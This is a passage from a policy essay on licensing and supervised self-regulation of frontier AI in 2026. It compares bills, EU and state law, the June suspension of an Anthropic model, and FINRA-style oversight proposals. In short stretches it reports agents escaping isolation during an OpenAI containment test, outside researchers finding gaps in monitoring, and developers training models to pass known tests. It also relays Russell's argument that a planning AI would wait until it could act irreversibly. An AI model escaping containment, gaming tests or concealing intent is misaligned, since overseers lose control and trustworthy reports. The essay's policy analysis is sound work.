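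Russell's barrier has the same weakness if it only blocks release. Elsewhere in the NDTV interview, he goes further and asks for guarantees that nobody can build an uncontrollable system, "let alone" deploy it.

Advocates therefore want models to be checked earlier. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft called the SAFE AI Act, under which government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models improve or how much goes into developing them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), published in the law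 journal Just Security, argues that limits on frontier development can be verified and independently audited.

The table sets out six proposals that were before Congress or in circulation in early December 2026. None was law.

| Proposal | What needs approval first | What it covers | Power to stop | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | release | advanced models | refusal of approval | Hashim and colleagues |
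| SAFE AI Act (draft) | no general permit, but government tests before internal use and release | frontier models | blocking a release, emergency halts, limits on growth in capability | Hashim and colleagues |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | nothing | frontier models | blocking dangerous models | Hashim and colleagues |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | development and release | advanced models, with superintelligence banned outright | disconnecting, altering or disabling a system | Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* |
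| National AI Charter Act (outline only) | running an AI company, and releasing a high-risk system | AI companies of every size | reapproval every ten years | Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) |
| AI Kill Switch Act | nothing | costly systems with large revenues | orders to slow or shut down | Broadband Breakfast |

To license training rather than release, a regulator would have to judge a model that does not exist yet. It could examine only the developer's precautions, such as how well the developer isolates the training environment, who watches the model and what result would make the developer stop training. Licensing in two steps, as with reactors, could partly solve this problem. A developer could get permission to train based on its precautions, then submit test results to get permission to use the model. By then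 the company would have spent a lot of money and would press hard for the second permission, as would a company with a half-built reactor.

### The threshold

A licensing law has to specify which AI models need a licence. This is harder than identifying a nuclear reactor because models fall along a continuous range, and most proposals set a threshold based on the amount of computing used in training. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, meaning individual arithmetic steps. A company with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach that total in 29 days.

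A regulator can check this line, and a developer knows before training starts whether a model will cross it. But the amount of computing is a weaker guide to a model's danger than the size of a reactor's core is to the heat it must shed. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twice 10^25 operations to train and would need a licence, although far more capable systems have since replaced it. As developers find more efficient methods, a dangerous model may fall below the line. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it tools or more time to work on each problem.

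Thresholds based on money also have gaps. The Kill Switch Act applies if the computing used to train a system cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. As described, the act might not cover a new model during its first months on the market, however capable the model was.

One way to keep a licensing law current is to let the regulator change which AI it covers. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would let the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence adjust the definition of "advanced" AI as the technology changes. This would give one official great discretion over which companies need permission to work.

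Another reply is to grade models by danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own safeguards, and that AI has no comparable scale. The paper proposes that federal agencies publish one within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Such a scale would be more useful than a count of computing operations for deciding whether to allow a model's release, but less useful for deciding who may train one, because a developer can measure most of a model's dangerous abilities only after building it. A workable licensing system would probably need to filter models by computing first and apply a hazard scale after training.

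### Evidence and the pass mark

Risk assessment can estimate a reactor's probability of failure, but no accepted method does this for an AI model. A developer would therefore have to rely heavily on testing, which can provide only limited evidence of safety.

If a model fails with probability *p* each time it is used, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3, so passing *n* tests in a row establishes with 95 per cent confidence only that *p* is below about 3/*n*. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Showing by observation alone that a system meets Russell's limit for extinction risk, 1 in 100 million a year, would take about 300 million years of trouble-free operation.

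Nobody could test a reactor that way either, so engineers estimate its reliability from that of its parts. The arithmetic also assumes that the tests resemble real use. That assumption is weaker for a general-purpose model than for a power reactor, which serves a single purpose, because people give the model tasks that its developer never thought of.

Russell's comparison with medicines answers some of this. Drug regulators require trials on people like those who will take the drug, then watch for side effects after approval, rather than calculating a failure rate from first principles. Something similar could work for common AI failures and for some kinds of misuse, since testers can try the same tricks as an attacker. It works badly for loss of control, because that failure could endanger everyone even during a test, unlike a drug that kills a patient in a trial.

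The AEC's early practice of assuming that severe accidents would happen may be a better model. An AI regulator could assume that a model will try to escape and require the developer to show that its isolation, monitoring and shutdown procedures hold. OpenAI's exercise during its September pause produced this kind of evidence, and its agents got out. A licence requiring such a test would at least have made OpenAI repair the faults it exposed before continuing. The licence still could not put an upper limit on the harm a far more capable system could do if it got past every barrier, which the AEC tried to do for reactors.

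The bills differ on who should collect the evidence. Under SAFE, government staff would test the models, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent verification organisations. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), under the July version of that bill a new Commerce Department official would license these organisations, but the models would not need a licence.

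A regulator also needs a pass mark that specifies a harm and its permitted probability. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. For the permitted probability, it refers to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which leaves someone to decide what is acceptable. The revised bill sets no binding federal standards.

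Advocates can reply that individual nuclear plants don't have to meet the NRC's safety goals to get a licence either. An AI licence could prescribe safeguards for each hazard level, much as a reactor licence rests on detailed rules. This would be workable, and probably much better than letting each developer choose its own safeguards. But the authority could certify only that the developer had taken the prescribed precautions, not that the remaining risk was as small as a reactor's, as premise 2 requires.

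### Taking a licence back

The NRC knows where a reactor is and can order it to shut down. An AI model is a file of numbers that anyone with a copy and enough computers can run. If a developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, revoking the developer's licence does not stop other people from running their copies.

A company that runs a model only on computers it owns or rents can withdraw it by cutting off every customer at once, provided it has kept the means to do so. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* quotes a supporter who points out that no law guarantees this. The Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep a working way to shut their models down and to report incidents within 15 days. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. The larger sum is about a seventh of Anthropic's reported daily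 computing commitments, so a company that expected to win a race might pay it. The Sanders and Casar bill goes much further, with loss of authorisation and up to 20 years in prison for some of those responsible.

Penalties cannot bring back a model once its weights are published, so a regulator would have reason to demand stronger evidence before approving open weights than before approving a model that stays behind a company's own controls. The regulator could withdraw a closed model only if its weights had not been stolen, so the licence would have to require protection against theft from the start of training.

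### How much one agency can cover

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, doubts that any agency could do all this. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he compares such an agency with the Food and Drug Administration and says the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for a single licensing body to "get its hands around them all". He also expects AI companies and their opponents to put political pressure on it, and he thinks licensing would concentrate too much power over a technology that will be used throughout the economy. He wrote this in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic had announced a model called Mythos that it considered too good at hacking to release generally. He does not think leaving the industry alone would work either, and prefers disclosure rules, government testing for national security risks, and private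 organisations that check companies' claims.

The objection about scope has a fairly good answer. The NRC licenses power stations without regulating everything people do with electricity, and an AI authority could likewise confine itself to a few severe hazards. Under the hazard-scale proposal, examiners would look only at national security and would leave content moderation and business decisions alone. Other advocates would go further, and Ball's warning applies well to a licence like the one in Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter proposal. That proposal would also put union and public-interest members on boards, bar chartered companies from search and social media, and forbid one company to own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. It does not define "AI company".

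Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear systems, argued in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023) that nuclear-style safety regulation would cover every component of an AI system and would address harms that AI already causes, as well as a possible future catastrophe. For a language model, the components would presumably include the training data, the surrounding software and the tools it can use.

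Khlaaf's argument exposes a weakness in the narrow licence. Reactor analysts use records of ordinary faults to estimate the risk of rare disasters, and an authority that ignored everyday failures in AI systems would lack much of the data it needed to understand severe ones. It could collect reports of these failures, as INPO does with near misses, without requiring permission for every use. That would partly meet her point without an agency as large as the one Ball fears. A narrower remit would not address his other worry, the political power of whoever grants the licence.

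### Rivals abroad

An American licensing system would not bind Chinese developers. When NDTV asked Russell whether regulation would let China win, he said that the United States, China and other countries need to agree on minimum standards, because losing control of an AI system anywhere endangers everyone. He cited as a precedent the ban on CFCs, the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer. The ban shows that states can act together against a shared danger, but chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and a state that gave up a lead in AI would get nothing comparable in return.

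The Common Dreams essay argues that inspectors would know where to look, because a handful of factories make the most advanced chips and frontier training needs huge data centres. It cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as proof that adversaries can accept inspection. By its account, the United States has offered China no verifiable agreement, and President Trump accepted only a channel for discussing AI incidents after his September summit with President Xi. Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

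Chips are easier to count than software, but only if states enforce their own controls. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. They also describe allegations that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer based in Singapore, helped provide restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department restricted Megaspeed's trade only in November, after a months-long investigation had passed from one department to another.

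A national licence requirement can still cover foreign companies that sell their models in the country. The European Union applies its AI rules to any developer that sells a model there, wherever it trained the model. Such rules do not cover a model that a foreign company or army keeps for itself.

The strength of this objection depends on how long the review takes. A 30-day government examination would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of the lead over China that Amodei estimates. By 1970, a construction permit for a reactor took more than 18 months, a delay that would use up the whole lead. Someone who takes the race with China seriously can accept a short licence review, but not one as long as a reactor's unless China agrees to wait as well.

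### The law in December 2026

None of the main laws on frontier AI in Europe or the United States requires developers to get an authority's approval before they train, use or release a general-purpose model.

The European Union's AI Act grants the strongest powers. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the dangers it finds and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can take a model off the market, but developers do not need its permission to release one, as they would under a licensing system. It is less certain how far the Act applies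 to a model that a company uses only internally.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A company that breaks these rules faces fines of up to $1 million. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Illinois has also passed a frontier statute, but none of the three laws creates a licence.

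No federal statute requires a licence for frontier AI. The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified test of AI hacking ability and invited developers to share their most capable models with the government for up to 30 days before release, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 3, 2026* (2026). The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

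Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act the same month, but only as a discussion draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page draft with a title on frontier AI, and reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. The draft would have overridden state rules for three years. According to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026), Anthropic told Congress on 10 June not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law, and asked for compulsory independent tests of the most powerful models. The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, whose latest version would override only weaker state laws.

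Opinion in Congress moved quickly after that. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, though still in exchange for overriding state laws. By December three serious bills included that power, and none overrode stronger state laws. Democrats had won both chambers in November, but *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) found no consensus on what a final law should contain. The president resists anything that might hinder the industry, and Democrats, with about 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect only 18 months after it passed, though the power to issue emergency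 halts would begin almost immediately.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies that signed the voluntary White House accord agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American government has nevertheless stopped a frontier model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of a system it offered privately as Mythos 5. The Commerce Department applied export controls to both models on 12 June, three days after the release and ten days after the order that disclaimed licensing, and the public lost access. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* attributes the decision to alarming hacking abilities found in tests. A couple of weeks later Anthropic announced that the government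 had lifted the restrictions.

On 26 June, OpenAI then previewed GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Sam Altman said the government had requested this. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing regime and starkly contradict the June order. The contradiction is more political than legal, since the clause applies only to what that section of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department acted under its export powers. But the practical effect was close to what the order disclaimed. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so its cooperation was voluntary only in a weak sense.

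These cases settle one practical question in the licensing advocates' favour by showing that a government can take a closed model away from the public at short notice, and that companies will hold a release while officials examine it. Gilman reports Russell as saying that the White House was quietly discussing a regime like the Food and Drug Administration's with the main AI companies, which would have been unthinkable six months earlier.

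A government that licenses AI models without publishing its standards could abuse that power. A reactor operator refused a licence can read the rules it failed to meet and contest the decision, but Anthropic had no published standard to consult when the administration acted against Mythos. In August the administration reportedly finished its framework for testing frontier models and kept it secret. It was already fighting Anthropic in court over whether to label the company a "supply chain risk", so without published reasons outsiders cannot tell whether the action against Mythos was a safety decision or a reprisal. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate, but raises the possibility of a government giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other.

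Ball had raised the same fear about concentrated power from the other side of politics, as a reason not to license at all. June's events suggest that doing without a licensing law does not avoid the problem, since the administration used another power, without the hearings and written reasons that a statute could require. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to permit temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Investors would also have reason to welcome fixed rules. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, described the government's ability to shut down Anthropic's product as a new risk to its share offering.

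### Waiting for a Chernobyl-scale disaster

Russell recalls a chief executive saying that a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" would be the best case. The executive did not expect governments to step in before one, and thought the alternative was something larger and irreversible. The remark is secondhand and its author is unnamed, so we can't check whether he meant any intervention or only a binding law. The June 2026 suspension proved him wrong if he meant any intervention, because the government acted on test results before anyone had died. The United States still has no such binding law, so on the narrower reading he has been right about it so far.

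When Gilman asked what such a disaster might look like, Russell suggested an engineered disease, or a cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity or froze its financial system for weeks and killed people who depended on hospitals and deliveries of medicine. He estimated that Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost about a trillion dollars in today's money, and that Covid killed 20 million and cost 16 trillion dollars. An AI disaster large enough to change the law could fall anywhere in that range or beyond it.

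Nuclear history partly supports the chief executive's view, since it took the Three Mile Island accident to bring about INPO and stricter rules. But the United States had already required licences for 25 years, so the accident led to improvements in an existing system. A country that waits for its first AI disaster would have to write the rules and find inspectors during the emergency.

Russell gave NDTV another reason not to wait. He said an AI system capable of planning would have no incentive to cause a disaster that people could recover from, because governments would respond by shutting the industry down, so it would hold back until it could act irreversibly. A weaker system, or a person misusing one, could still provide a warning, and the attack on Hugging Face arguably did. But if Russell is right, the systems that most need licensing are the least likely to cause an accident that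 would lead to a licensing law.

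## The case for self-governance, alone or under state supervision

A country that wants to act before the first disaster still has to decide who writes the rules. Tam's *United States*, a legal overview from November 2026, describes the Trump administration's policy as largely one of voluntary safeguards led by the industry. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that officials privately considered a completely hands-off policy untenable after June's interventions against Anthropic and OpenAI.

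Company leaders do not defend pure self-governance either. By July, according to Axios, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release. The arguments for self-governance are therefore mostly arguments against giving the state too much power too soon, and some are strong.

### Knowledge and speed

A developer's staff know what data they used to train a model, how they trained it and which tests it failed, and some of this is not written down. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, a Lawfare article, Thomas (2026) adds that government pay and hiring rules make it hard to employ people who could interpret the records. In the Los Angeles Times, David Victor warns that review by people who don't know what to look for "can be worse than nothing". Such reviewers could approve a dangerous model and create false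 confidence in it.

But a company that knows its system well may still have reasons not to look for faults, and outsiders sometimes find what insiders miss. METR and Redwood Research, for example, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Governments also know things that companies don't. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, lists classified intelligence, expertise in biological and nuclear defence, and secure computers as assets that no private company can replicate. An engineer who tests a model by asking it how to make a weapon may not have the clearance to find out whether its answer would work.

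The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, who heads the organisation Fathom, accept in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that governments lack technical knowledge, but they think only a government can speak for the public. A developer's engineers may be the best judges of how likely a model is to help a terrorist, but how much of that risk other people should bear is a question of value, on which the engineers have no special authority. Their knowledge is a good reason to involve them in testing, but not to let them decide how much risk is acceptable.

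Companies can also change their rules in weeks. An American agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons before it can change a binding rule, and Congress may take years to change a law. Thomas calls this the pacing problem and points out that rules written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4.

The same freedom lets a company weaken its rules quickly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary named after OpenAI's proposal, Khan (2026) observes that an institution free to adapt is also open to constant influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. Publishing a change and hearing objections takes time, but it makes it harder to weaken rules unnoticed.

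### Tests that go out of date

A law can be wrong from the start if it prescribes tests before anyone knows what to measure. Khan notes that two of the four kinds of danger covered by OpenAI's proposal have no accepted measure. These are loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Even defining terms can take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, and four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

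In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a broader reason for caution about early restrictions. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. That would leave time to learn which harms occur. They would rather help society withstand and recover from accidents and attacks than restrict who may build powerful AI. If they are right, licensing AI development is premature. But they also support transparency rules and regulation of how people use AI, so they are not defending self-governance.

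This argument depends on the harms being small enough to recover from, which people who fear extinction deny. Slow adoption would not guarantee that, because a model can do damage before it has any customers, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

Congress also does not have to write the tests into law, because it can create a body to write and revise them. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) recommends that such a body certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one date, and that it state plainly that its early results are provisional. Self-governance has the same measurement problem. If nobody knows how to measure loss of control, a company's assurance that its model is safe rests on the same poor evidence as a regulator's would.

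### Incumbents and capture

Licensing can protect large companies from competition. A licence that cost $50 million a year in tests, audits and staff would take 1 per cent of the budget of a company that spends $5 billion a year on its models, but half the budget of a start-up that spends $100 million. Khan compares such requirements to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up tries to reach the frontier. David Sacks suspected the leading companies of wanting regulation for this reason. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions on who may build AI partly because they concentrate power.

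Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so the cost of compliance is not much of a barrier. This is convincing only as long as the law covers only the companies that build such models. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold of computing would catch smaller companies too, so someone has to keep updating it. Established companies might prefer to leave it unchanged. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), a more detailed proposal from July, therefore has a government agency update the threshold.

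A licensing authority may also come to serve the companies it licenses, as Japan's nuclear regulator did. But self-governance has this conflict of interest from the start, because the company regulates itself. Hadfield and Freedman add that self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules by making companies look accountable when they are not.

Companies can influence a future regulator by proposing what it should regulate. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes this criticism of Google, which wants a special regulator for the most advanced models and would leave everyday uses of AI largely to existing law. One advantage of such a narrow remit is that it would keep the regulator out of most of the economy. The objection is to letting Google define the remit when it sells both advanced models and everyday AI products.

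### Liability for a loss nobody can pay

Sacks also argued that companies are already careful because they fear lawsuits and losing customers. For ordinary harms, this is a good argument. American law requires companies to take reasonable care, and Hadfield and Freedman report that people are already suing AI developers over self-harm linked to chatbots. Courts judge harm after it happens, so nobody has to predict every danger in advance.

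The argument fails for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Suppose a disaster would cost $16 trillion, Russell's estimate for Covid, and a company worth $1 trillion can take a precaution that reduces the disaster's probability by one in a thousand. The precaution is worth 0.001 × $16 trillion, or $16 billion, to society. But the company can lose only what it owns, so the precaution is worth 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, to its shareholders. If the precaution costs $5 billion, a company that cares only about profit will not take it, even if a court is certain to hold the company liable.

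Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages it would owe. Thomas expects AI developers to discount their liability for catastrophes for this reason, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. The fear of losing customers is limited as a deterrent in the same way, because a bankrupt company has no more business to lose.

Courts could try to make up for damages too large for a company to pay by awarding extra damages for near misses. If there were 100 near misses for every disaster, each would have to cost the responsible company an extra $150 billion to cover $15 trillion in unpayable damages. But nobody knows the real ratio, and Thomas objects that a legislature or the courts would first have to define a near miss. A company facing such a penalty would also have a strong motive to hide its near misses.

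Insurance does not remove the ceiling either. Thomas points out that a nuclear plant has $500 million of private cover, less than the $750 million to $2 billion for a single commercial aircraft. Cyber insurers took decades to make their customers safer, and did so largely by requiring well-known precautions, such as prompt software updates. There is no comparable list for preventing an AI catastrophe. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable, so even this market solution needs the state to act first.

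### How American stockbrokers regulate one another

The replies so far suggest using the industry's knowledge and speed without letting it make the final decisions. American finance has done this since 1934 through self-regulatory organisations supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One of these, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), is the model for most of the 2026 AI proposals.

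Every American brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities. More than 3,000 do, and their fees pay for a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. The board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who must have no material business relationship with a member firm.

According to Thomas, a minor change to the rules takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. For a major change, FINRA must first hear public comments and get the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA's staff examine member firms and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

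The SEC's role is also a constitutional requirement, because American courts do not allow Congress to give a private body the power to make law unless a government agency controls how the body uses it. With that control in place, competitors can agree on binding standards without breaking antitrust law. A careful firm also need not worry that a rival will gain an advantage by ignoring the rules, because the rival has to obey them too. Supervised self-regulation therefore answers premise 3 more fully than INPO's peer pressure.

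FINRA's history also includes failures. A scandal broke in 1994 over Nasdaq dealers who had avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at customers' expense. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats for the public. Neither FINRA nor the SEC caught Bernard Madoff's huge investment fraud before he confessed in 2008. Thomas writes that the SEC has still repeatedly concluded that the model's expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh its weaknesses.

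An AI version of FINRA would have perhaps a dozen members. A supervisor could watch them more closely than anyone can watch 3,000 brokers, but each would have far more influence. FINRA can expel a small broker with little effect on the market, whereas expelling Google or OpenAI would affect millions of customers and cause a political fight. The findings would also be more dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues say that no FINRA examination has ever produced a finding that was itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every frontier model would produce such findings routinely and would be a major target for spies.

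### The proposals of 2026

Victor's proposal most closely resembles INPO. In the Los Angeles Times, he suggests starting the consortium with as few companies as possible and expanding it later. He welcomes Amodei's embedded evaluators but thinks they lack the independence such a system needs.

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a standards body modeled on FINRA. It would set tests for dangerous abilities and at first revise them about every quarter. It would eventually keep some tests secret, because developers who know the questions can train a model to pass. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

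A month earlier, Google, which owns Hassabis's company, called its version a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). The FARO would begin by auditing each year whether a company follows its own safety framework, and would move to common standards as it developed them. A company with a lax framework could therefore pass the early audits.

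OpenAI would give the main role to the state. Its proposal would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before public release. Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year, and CAISI would certify private assessors for further technical reviews.

On 9 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state give credentials to independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires a developer to obtain an audit as a condition of doing business, though an audit can reduce its liability. Developers may therefore still assess themselves, although Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405,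 says in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the industry cannot "simply grade its own homework".

The Californian scheme resembles an older idea that Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called regulatory markets. In their theory, a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must hire one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. SB 813 also has state-approved private overseers, but it doesn't require companies to use them. Hadfield and Freedman's 2026 version would also start with incentives, such as better protection in court and lower insurance premiums for developers that submit to verification.

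The table compares who would pay, appoint the overseers, see the evidence and have the power to stop a model.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who appoints | Who sees the evidence | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victor's consortium | presumably the member companies | presumably the member companies | the consortium's engineers | nobody outside the developer |
| Hassabis's standards body | mostly the industry | not specified; the board includes independent experts | the body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | nobody at first, later the body |
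| Google's FARO | the industry | not specified; independent and industry directors | auditors, who report to FARO in confidence | not spelled out; a federal agency has the final say over FARO |
| OpenAI's blueprint | taxpayers for CAISI, developers for annual audits | the government for CAISI; developers choose their auditors | CAISI and the auditors; developers publish CAISI's findings | nobody outside the developer |
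| Thomas's design | users of computing, through a levy | the board, subject to a government veto | the body's examiners | the body before release, a federal agency afterwards |
| California's SB 813 | presumably developers that want an audit | the state approves verifiers, developers choose among them | the verifier | nobody outside the developer |
| Regulatory markets | developers | the state licenses private regulators, developers choose among them | the private regulator | the state, if it makes approval a condition of sale |

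#### Money and appointments

An overseer that depends on a company's money may go easy on it. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to that of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers paid the agencies to rate their securities. Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. They also want companies to commit money and access together for several years, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

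Thomas would put a levy on providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to everyone using their machines. No single developer could then threaten the budget. The levy need not raise much. He puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so 200 of them would cost $200 million, about 0.4 per cent of what Anthropic alone has reportedly committed to spend on computing in an average year.

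He also changed his mind about the board between April and July. He first gave every company a seat, then proposed that companies elect a smaller number of representatives and that independent governors outnumber them by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, and the supervising agency could veto the choice. This would keep out anyone the industry distrusted, but it would also let the industry block an effective critic.

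#### Evidence

The public would learn little from Google's audits. A company could correct the faults an auditor found before the report was finalised, and the report would then go to FARO in confidence. This would protect trade secrets and details that hackers could use, and give companies a reason to fix faults quickly, but outsiders might never learn that a fault had existed.

California's rules on auditors' independence are stricter than current practice. AB 1405 forbids auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or having a business interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Accenture has business ties to Anthropic, so it might have difficulty meeting that standard in an audit of Anthropic covered by the law.

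#### The power to stop a model

The proposals differ most on this power. OpenAI writes that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules, but under its plan CAISI could only recommend changes, leaving the developer to decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI wants several sources of expertise instead of one gatekeeper, and worries that slow reviews would discourage companies from releasing improvements in small steps. Khan replies that, under this deadline rule, the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff to meet its deadlines.

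This also conflicts with Axios's report that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all proposed bodies able to limit access to dangerous models. OpenAI's written plan gives CAISI no such power. Khan says Anthropic's plan does, and describes a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse a release after a failed test.

In Thomas's design, a company whose model scored above a set level on a test for biological danger would have to run further safety tests and submit the results. If the results were inadequate, the company would have to add safeguards or the body would block the release. If the company released the model anyway, the supervising agency could suspend it. The same tests would also apply before a company used a model internally, so the design would cover more than Hassabis's review before public release.

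Thomas would apply the rules to foreign models by barring American cloud companies from offering any that had not passed. Individuals could still get around the ban, but he expects it to cover most business use.

### What exists in December 2026

None of the national bodies described here appears to have opened by early December, although Hassabis had hoped his would be working by the end of the year. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with help from the industry. According to Thomas, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the regulator would report to the SEC. In September the administration instead announced the voluntary White House accord, which creates no such regulator.

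The industry already has the Frontier Model Forum, which Thomas calls the closest thing to a self-regulatory organisation for AI. In April its members included every major frontier developer except xAI. But no law requires a company to join, and no agency supervises the forum or enforces its advice.

Most of California's new system has not yet taken effect. AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from January 2029, though Newsom signed an order on 18 September that brought forward some of the two laws' deadlines by about a year. According to Mondaq, the order also raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies and creating a "kill switch" that the government would verify. Tam reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Supervised self-regulation therefore has good precedents in other industries, but for frontier AI it is still a set of designs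 with no track record.

### Who can dismiss the overseer

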